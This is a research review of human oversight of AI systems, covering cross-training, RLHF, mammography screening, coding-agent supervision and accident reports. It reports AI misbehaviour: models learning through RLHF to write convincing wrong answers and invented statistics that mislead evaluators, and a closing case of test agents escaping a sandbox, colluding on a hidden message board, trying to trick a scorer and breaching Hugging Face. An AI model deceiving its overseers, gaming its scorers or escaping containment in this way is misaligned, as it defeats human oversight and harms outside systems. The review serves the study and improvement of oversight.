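Both of these methods treat the human as fixed. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (2013), Nikolaidis and Shah let the person and the robot adapt to each other by swapping jobs, as human crews do when they cross-train. The task was to place screws in three positions and drill them. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want each one drilled before they place the next.

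The person and the robot first practise their normal roles in a virtual environment, with the person placing the screws and the robot drilling. The software counts what the person does in each situation. Suppose it starts with the equivalent of four observations, in two of which the person waited for the drill. If the person then waits six times in a row, the estimated probability that they will wait rises from 2/4 to 8/10.

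The person and the robot then swap roles, so the person drills and the robot places screws the way it predicts the person would. Whenever the person takes an action in the robot's role, the software adds a fixed bonus to the value of that action in that situation. The software then recalculates the robot's plan, and the person and the robot return to their normal roles for another round.

Nikolaidis and Shah tested this with 36 people. They deliberately started the robot with a plan that differed from each person's stated preference. In the comparison condition, people trained the robot by rating each of its actions as good, neutral or bad. When the teams later did the task, cross-trained partners spent 71% more time moving at the same time (p = .02), and the people in those teams spent 41% less time idle (p = .04) and trusted the robot more.

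A demonstration probably taught the robot more than a rating did, because it showed what the person wanted, not only whether they liked the result. An overseer could do the assistant's job on a few reports to show which evidence they find useful and in what order. But no order of drilling was wrong, so the robot could safely learn to do whatever its partner preferred. An assistant that learned to reach the verdicts its overseer preferred would be useless as a second check, so it should learn what is true from another source and learn from the overseer only how to present evidence.

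In a later version of this work, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (2015), Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues discuss using the robot's model of its partner to assess human errors. An assistant that had learned that an overseer always opens the source before approving a report could raise an alert when they stopped doing so. But it might also raise an alert when the overseer had found a better way to work.

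### Practising variations together

Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017) point out in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* that cross-training becomes impractical in large teams or when the roles are very different. A person cannot usefully take over from a language model that reads a thousand pages a minute. The researchers therefore turned to perturbation training, which lets everyone keep their own role.

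Their algorithm, AdaPT, stores what the robot learned from each variation the team has practised. When the team faces a new variation, the robot uses the most relevant of these earlier experiences as a starting point for learning. The person and the robot also exchange information while they decide what to do.

Thirty-six people each trained with a robot partner in a simulated environment. When the new task differed most from the one they had practised last, teams that had practised variations did better than teams that had repeated one procedure (p < .05). Another 12 people trained in simulation and then worked successfully with a physical robot that took spoken commands.

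These robot studies suggest that cross-training and perturbation training can both work with a machine on the team, at least for small, well-defined tasks. But the variations used in practice were slight changes to the task itself. An oversight team also has to cope when the system it oversees starts making different errors, and a new model version may make errors unlike any in the assistant's experience.

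### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train the overseen system to produce work that is easier to check. The OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model only to get grade-school mathematics problems right made its written solutions harder for people to evaluate. To address this, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier.

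In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers. They then trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. A solution that did not fit the role always earned less than one that did, no matter how convincing it was, so the helpful prover could not gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer.

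The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds of training. People who checked solutions under time pressure also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although the training had used only the small verifier. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

People became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions because its mistakes grew subtler. Training had made the verifier better at catching such mistakes, but the people had received no training. An instructor could use a sneaky prover to supply practice cases, since its errors are plausible and the correct answers are known. This might partly solve the problem of planted errors being too crude, though errors designed to fool a small model may differ from those a system makes by accident.

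### How a model learns to convince

The game works because the researchers had an answer key. For many tasks nobody has one, so developers reward outputs that people approve of. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the main model to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will judge well.

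The main objection to training an AI on its partner's approval is that approval can rise without the work improving. Suppose an overseer approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the model is right half of the time. The overseer then approves 65% of its answers. If the model learns to write more persuasive wrong answers, so that the overseer approves 65% of those too, overall approval rises to 77.5%. The model could get the same approval by raising its accuracy from 50% to 75%. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier to learn, which on hard tasks may well be persuasion.

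The developer may not notice, because the approval figures improve and quick checks of a few answers also rely on human judgement. In an oversight team, the overseen system could learn to hide its errors, and an assistant trained on its overseers' ratings could learn to write convincing but mistaken warnings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, when nobody is trying to produce a deceptive model. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

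For the questions, they tried two rewards, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests. Human evaluators in their pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests, so this reward was realistic even though it may seem to encourage cheating. It matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators matched one another.

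They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Judgements in error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
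| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the models were trained, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Evaluators also tried at least as hard. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

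The models had become better at avoiding the signs of error people look for. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent and sometimes included convincing invented statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote.

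The size of the effect may depend on the time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 4,000 words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had only three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Overseers with more time might do better, though many real overseers have no more than three minutes. The models were also small by current standards, and the study cannot show whether being right or being persuasive would become easier with larger models.

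### What might prevent it

One remedy is to reward actual correctness instead. When Wen and colleagues did this, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The helpful prover's reward also depended on correctness. The team-optimised models described earlier avoid the problem too, because they learned from known right answers. But organisations need human oversight most on tasks where nobody can supply those answers in bulk.

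Another reply is to use different judges for training and testing, so that a model cannot pass the test by exploiting its trainers' quirks. This catches a model that has learned one person's weaknesses, but it doesn't help with weaknesses that people share. Wen's evaluators had not supplied the rewards used in training, and the models still misled them. The problem was exposed by comparing the evaluators' judgments with a better standard, which was answers agreed by several readers without time limits and full sets of tests for the programs. A separate judge therefore needs more time or better evidence than the training judge. A few hundred thorough checks may be feasible even if thousands are not. The developer should also keep the results out of training, or the model may eventually learn to satisfy the second judge too.

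Wen and colleagues had less success with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from a model trained in the ordinary way. An organisation that tests its detectors only on models deliberately trained to misbehave may therefore overestimate its protection against errors that arise in ordinary training.

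### Handlers who are there from the start

An overseer who meets an AI system only after its training has missed most of its mistakes. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people responsible for opaque AI systems in areas such as medicine and war should work with those systems from training onward, as handlers do with military dogs. Wood argues that a handler's trust in a dog comes from familiarity. A pet owner may know when something is wrong with the animal, even if an animal psychologist could better explain its behaviour.

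Under this proposal, handlers would learn what data the system trains on, see which mistakes it makes and how developers correct them, and try to trick or break it. Once the system was in use, they would decide when it was safe to let it act and would be responsible for the result. After a failure, they would help diagnose it and have a say in any retraining. Wood calls this a sketch and reports no experiment.

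The proposal has some indirect support from the spacecraft simulator study, where seeing an aid fail prepared people better than a warning alone. Handlers who tried to break a system would see many failures, but these would need to be varied, because students who saw one kind of failure learned little about the others.

Wood acknowledges that AI systems differ from dogs in several ways. A fault in one networked system can spread to many others, and a single mistake is more likely to indicate a wider defect. People can also grow too attached to machines. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot.

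Unlike a dog, a model can be replaced by a new version that makes experience with the old one misleading, as players of the Marvin game found. Most organisations also buy language models that another company has already trained, so their overseers could realistically join only the later stages, when somebody adapts the model to local work and tests it.

Familiarity also seems unlikely to produce the reliable "gut feelings" Wood hopes for. A handler can learn to read a dog's posture because the dog is not trying to look calm and its behaviour soon shows whether the handler was right. RLHF can remove the visible signs of error from a model's output, as it did in Wen's study, and an overseer may never find out that an approved answer was wrong. Overseers would need quick feedback on their judgements, including their approvals.

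Handlers who took part in training could even make the problem worse. If their approval served as the reward, the system might learn to make the errors they overlook, and the handlers would be the people least able to catch those errors. An organisation could reduce this risk by letting handlers observe and attack the system while basing the reward on known answers or other people's approval. Somebody else should also check a sample of what the handlers approve.

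A fairly inexpensive experiment could test the proposal. Researchers could randomly assign overseers to spend 20 hours either helping to train and break a system or practising with the finished version. They would count how many unfamiliar errors each group caught, and count again after updating the system. Because both groups would spend the same number of hours, practice time could not explain any difference between them.

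## Field trials and routine use

Breast-cancer screening provides the best evidence on whether a division of work between people and AI holds up over months of ordinary cases, which an afternoon's experiment cannot show. Radiologists in southwest Sweden worked with an AI system for 20 months, and researchers then waited two years to see which cancers the screening had missed.

### Deciding how many radiologists read an image

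In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Very few of the women have cancer, so the second reading seldom changes anything, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether AI could pick out the images that need a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

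1. The software, called Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score below 10, and two radiologists read those that score 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start but reads the image without any marks from the AI. If the score is 8 or more, the radiologist then turns on marks that highlight suspicious spots.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for tests or refers the case to a meeting of two radiologists. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, the instruction was to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

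Transpara determined only how much human attention each image received and never cleared or recalled anyone, whereas the routers in the judging experiments determined whose answer would count. In the trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read images alone.

In the control group, two radiologists read each image without AI. The same 16 radiologists served both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. This made it unlikely that one group would get the better readers.

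MASAI tested role design more than oversight, because the radiologists' main job was to find cancer, not to judge the AI. But they also checked the AI's marks and scores and could overrule them.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

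| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
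| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found 29% more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Few of the laboratory methods for combining people and AI gained nearly as much over the better of the two alone. MASAI had no group that relied on the AI alone, so it did not measure that gain, but its comparison with usual practice is the more useful one for a screening programme.

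The radiologists often disagreed with the AI. Of the women whose 655 examinations the AI put in the extra-high-risk group, they recalled only 38.9%, despite instructions to recall nearly all of them. A programme that automatically recalled everyone in this group would have recalled about 400 more women. If most of them were healthy, false alarms would have risen by as much as half. Hernström and colleagues therefore argue that the radiologist should keep the final decision.

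The advantage also seemed to grow. In the safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, Lång and colleagues counted 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, or about 20% more with AI. Subtracting those from the final totals leaves 94 and 59 for the women who joined later, or nearly 60% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI and perhaps trusting it more as they saw from follow-up tests when it had been right. This is possible, but the later numbers are small, so the change could easily be due to chance.

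### What the interval cancers add

A screening method can find more cancers without doing more good if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers is a better test because these are diagnosed between screenings, usually after causing symptoms. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just within the 20% limit, so the result met the criterion, but it did not show that the AI arrangement reduces interval cancers. An expert panel also notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the reduction was not statistically significant, though it still takes the trial as confirming that AI-supported reading has a future.

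The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but it should be interpreted carefully. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without). These two differences would be much closer if all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years. Some would probably not have been found until the next screening, and some might never have caused trouble. Sensitivity counts them all as successes, because a cancer that is never diagnosed does not count as missed.

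The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). These last two differences favour the AI group, but Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive results, not as statistical tests.

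The trial also cannot show which part of the procedure helped. Hernström and colleagues wanted the visible score to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, people who saw the AI's confidence beside its verdict followed the verdict too often. A score that predicts cancer well may do more good than harm, but it could also make a radiologist less alert to the occasional cancer with a low score.

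Other trials have divided the roles differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. A case went to group discussion if the AI's score was high enough, even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the radiologists' judgements independent of the AI, but it saves no readings unless the programme also drops a radiologist. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from its different software or from giving radiologists the AI's information while they read. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing AI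 as a replacement for the second reader.

### Why screening is a favourable case

The task in MASAI stayed the same. Every examination used the same make of machine and standard views of each breast, and every reading ended in a decision to recall or not, so radiologists and software could both become good at it. An overseer who has to review both a coding agent and a market report on the same day doesn't have this advantage.

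Researchers can also check screening decisions later. Follow-up tests, including a biopsy if needed, show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and the cancer registry reveals many of the missed cancers within two years. Without the registry, the researchers would have known how many cancers each group found but not how many it missed. Most organisations that review AI output never learn how many errors they missed, because nobody goes back to check the reports that an overseer approved.

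The trial could wait for that truth only because the software did not change. Version 1.7.0 of Transpara scored the images of all the women in the AI group. The final result appeared three years after the last of them joined, by which time a language model would have had several successors.

An update can matter even in this stable setting. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 of a mammography system, apparently the same product, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version. The newer version was therefore better at recognising cancers that radiologists already caught but no better on the ones they missed, so its accuracy rose without giving the team much more to gain. But many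 interval cancers may be impossible to see at screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of them looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

Another difference is that an AI system trained on its reviewers' approval may change how its output looks in response to what they approved before, as the models in the study by Wen and colleagues did, whereas a tumour's appearance does not depend on a radiologist's earlier decisions.

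### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Airport security officers also search images for something rare, but they have no registry, so an officer who misses a weapon will probably never know. Airports deal with this through *threat image projection*. During normal screening, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. An officer who raises the alarm gets a message that the threat was fictitious and checks the bag again without it. An officer who misses it also gets a message, and the software records the result in either case.

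The inserted images serve two purposes. They make threats less rare, and they measure how many threats each officer catches.

Laboratory research supports the first purpose. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert to rare ones afterwards. These experiments don't show that threat image projection leads officers to stop more real weapons, which would be hard to establish because an airport would have to know how many real weapons its officers had missed.

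The measurement also depends on the quality of the picture library. An officer who has seen the same fictitious pistol 20 times may recognise that picture without being better at spotting pistols. Crude errors planted in AI output have the same weakness.

Yin and colleagues' scheme of planted errors and bonuses, described earlier, is essentially threat image projection with bonuses added. An organisation could also plant errors without paying bonuses. It would slip faulty outputs into an overseer's normal queue, record whether the overseer stopped them and immediately tell the overseer that they were planted. Unlike a projected image of a gun, a faulty output can do damage if somebody acts on it. If the overseer approves a planted output, the software must therefore withdraw it before it reaches a customer, a patient's file or a working program.

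An organisation needs about 80 planted errors to estimate an overseer's catch rate to within ten percentage points, if the rate is around 70%. If the overseer reviews 100 outputs a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, that takes 40 working days. An estimate for a team of ten would take four days, at least if its members are similar. Individual scores would often arrive too late to help with a particular version of a model, but the team's score could be ready soon after each update.

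### Measuring reviewers instead of assuming they work

Many plans for using AI agents assume that a human will correct whatever the agent gets wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to make that assumption explicit. Their framework, from the data company Scale AI, rates an agent together with the people who review its work. In its simplest form, the agent's confidence decides which results an organisation accepts and which go to a reviewer:

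reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted results + share reviewed × success rate of review

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 audits of patient records and gets 730 right. The organisation accepts the 650 it is most confident about, of which 520 are right, and sends the other 350 to a clinician. If 90% of the reviews end in the right answer, the total is 520 + 315 = 835. If only 60% do, the total is 520 + 210 = 730, the same as the agent achieved alone, and the organisation has paid for 350 reviews without getting any more audits right.

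Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation either measure the success rate of review or assume it. To measure it, someone records whether each reviewed case ended in the right answer. Chatrath and colleagues note that the rate may depend on which cases reach the reviewer, since a stricter rule for accepting results changes how difficult the reviewed cases are.

A trial of the framework covered 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In an audit, the AI might have to determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The framework set a confidence threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. An organisation that compared only accuracy would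 have missed a considerable difference in staff costs.

No clinician reviewed anything in this case study. Chatrath and colleagues state that they assumed clinicians would have a success rate of 90%. In both the DeepMind study and the study by Xu and colleagues, unassisted crowdworkers scored well below that on the cases the AI was unsure about. Clinicians know far more about patient records than crowdworkers do about most subjects, but they may have less time.

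The framework sensibly addresses this doubt by reporting the lowest success rate at which an agent would still qualify. In the example above, a target of 76% requires reviewers to get 240 of the 350 cases right, or about 69%, before any allowance for chance. A hospital could test its reviewers against that figure, using planted errors or cases that specialists have settled. It would have to repeat the process after an update, since Chatrath and colleagues require a new evaluation whenever the agent changes materially.

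### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents are probably the most common AI systems that people supervise step by step. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to a separate Anthropic analysis, users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is plenty of time for the habit to form.

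Users have had two ways to avoid the prompts. They can confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little harm, but each new thing it needs to do there requires extra setup. They can also switch off all the prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, draws on millions of interactions. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A summary by jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% for people who have completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

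These two trends are compatible if experienced users have changed how they supervise. A user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because refusing the next action stops the agent, whereas a user who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in. The second method may well be better supervision than repeatedly clicking "approve", as long as the user is actually watching.

That condition gets harder to meet as the agent works for longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, passing Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Few people are likely to watch a 45-minute turn from start to finish, so in practice most will judge only the result.

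The reasons for the change are uncertain. Anthropic mentions growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. It adds, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may simply be adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have been more trusting from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which could mean that the agent needed less correction or that people had become less careful.

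None of these figures measures whether people intervened at the right moments. Suppose ten turns in every 100 contain a mistake worth stopping. A user who interrupts nine of the 100 might catch nine mistakes, or might catch two and interrupt the other seven times because they changed their mind about what they want. To tell these users apart, someone would have to check a sample of uninterrupted turns, or plant mistakes and see who notices.

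### Twelve graders and a machine

Supervising software that does one's old job can also be unpleasant. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check the points that an OpenAI model had awarded to 82 exam answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

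Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, even though they knew their task was to oversee the system. They soon found that they couldn't finish. They described the work as inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. One said the layout of the answers had pulled them back into old grading habits.

After thinking about it, they proposed checking only tests with zero or full points, tests with unusual answers, and tests where a few points decided whether a student passed. Some also suggested starting with the tests on which the AI was least confident. That would again route tests by confidence and leave the AI's confident mistakes unexamined.

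The participants' feelings could also have affected which errors they corrected. One looked for tests that the AI had graded too generously. This seemed efficient, but the participant felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI had failed unfairly and found this much more satisfying. If an organisation lets overseers choose what to check, they may therefore correct errors in one direction and not the other.

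Faas and colleagues identified four needs: to understand one's role, to understand the AI, to do something meaningful and to have contact with other people. They combined these with a psychological model of good work to produce 12 points for designers to consider. One design by participants, for example, had no "accept" button for individual tests, because such a button encourages people to regrade everything. Without the button, however, the organisation has no record of which tests anyone looked at.

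Some of the requests conflict with good oversight. Several participants wanted the AI to appear as a colleague with whom they could discuss cases and share responsibility, and one group gave it the form of a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may increase bias. The participants were few and young, and the workshops did not measure how many grading errors participants caught. The findings help explain why oversight jobs go wrong, but an organisation would have to test whether a more satisfying screen also improves checking.

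### Losing the skill to check

An overseer's ability to notice an AI's mistakes depends largely on being able to do the work without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues tested whether doctors keep the ability to work without AI in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

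Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10). All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to their never having learned the skill.

The study covered 1,443 procedures, but it was observational, so other changes at the centres between the two periods, such as in the patients or the workload, could have contributed to the drop. The results also don't show whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort. A doctor used to the highlights may still know what an adenoma looks like but search less actively when the highlights are missing. Effort might return within days once the AI is gone, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell which had happened.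 It also needs repeating because it included only 19 people in one specialty.

MASAI's results may not last if a screening programme adopts the AI for everybody. The Swedish radiologists in the trial rolled a die before each session, and so worked without AI in about half of their sessions. This gave them constant unaided practice, which radiologists in such a programme would lose. A programme could guard against this by keeping some unaided sessions and comparing each radiologist's results over time. This would use up some of the readings that the AI saves, but it would show whether skill was declining before the decline harmed many patients.

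### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

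These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists by name, such as grading students' work, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

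Neither article specifies how many hours of training an overseer needs, what the training should contain or what share of errors an overseer should catch. An organisation might try to comply with a short course that tells overseers about automation bias, but in the spacecraft simulator, most students who had received only a warning still missed the aid's first failure.

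## Accident and incident reports

Field trials measure how people oversee a system on ordinary days. Learning how oversight breaks down when a failure does serious damage requires reading investigators' reports. Useful questions for each case are who was watching, what they could see, what they had practised and how long the failure went unnoticed.

### A drill that did not match the emergency

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots were at the controls when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' finding that the inconsistent readings led the autopilot to disconnect, and that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the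 aircraft.

An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, so the copilots knew at once that they had to fly by hand. One of them then kept pulling the nose up until the wings lost lift and the aircraft stalled, but they did not recognise the danger. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and the pilots never referred to it. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

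The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) notes that the copilots had no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised that procedure only at low altitude, where climbing is usually safe, but climbing at cruising altitude can cause a stall. Training overseers on only one version of a failure may similarly teach them a response that makes another version worse. The aircraft's stall warning was also confusing, because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

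The organisations responsible had more warning than the crew. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France already knew the probes were deficient, and that replacement began two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied earlier icing events and decided not to require the change.

### One safety driver instead of two

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her and never correctly predicted her path. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. She had been looking at her phone during the trip and looked up only about a second before the impact.

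Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car. The second person mainly recorded events for the engineers, but would probably have noticed the driver using a phone. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber for weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency. A camera filmed the driver, but Uber rarely checked such recordings. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car.

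The copilots were paying attention but had not practised for their situation. In the Tempe crash, more practice at taking over would have made little difference, because the driver was not watching the road. Designing the role to include a second person or regular checks of the recordings might have helped.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the AI agents worked in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

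*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their test problems, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

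The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to a summary of its timeline by the blogger Philipp Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent. It did not yet know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

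OpenAI gives the rest of the sequence in the technical report it published that August. On 19 July, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI. The alert concerned a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Without the second attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out about the first.

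### Alerts before the breach

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
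- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

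The decision on 27 June is the most useful part of the case for designers of oversight teams. The responders had a working alarm, knew which test was involved and had the essential facts. They also had far more time than the copilots of Flight 447. But OpenAI says that even after the second alert, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board.

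OpenAI does not say what its responders had practised. Security teams usually prepare for human intruders, and a test of hacking skills produces suspicious activity even when it is going well, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. This inference suggests a drill that could have been run beforehand, in which an instructor shows responders alerts from several tests, some of which had crossed a forbidden boundary, and asks which tests they would stop.

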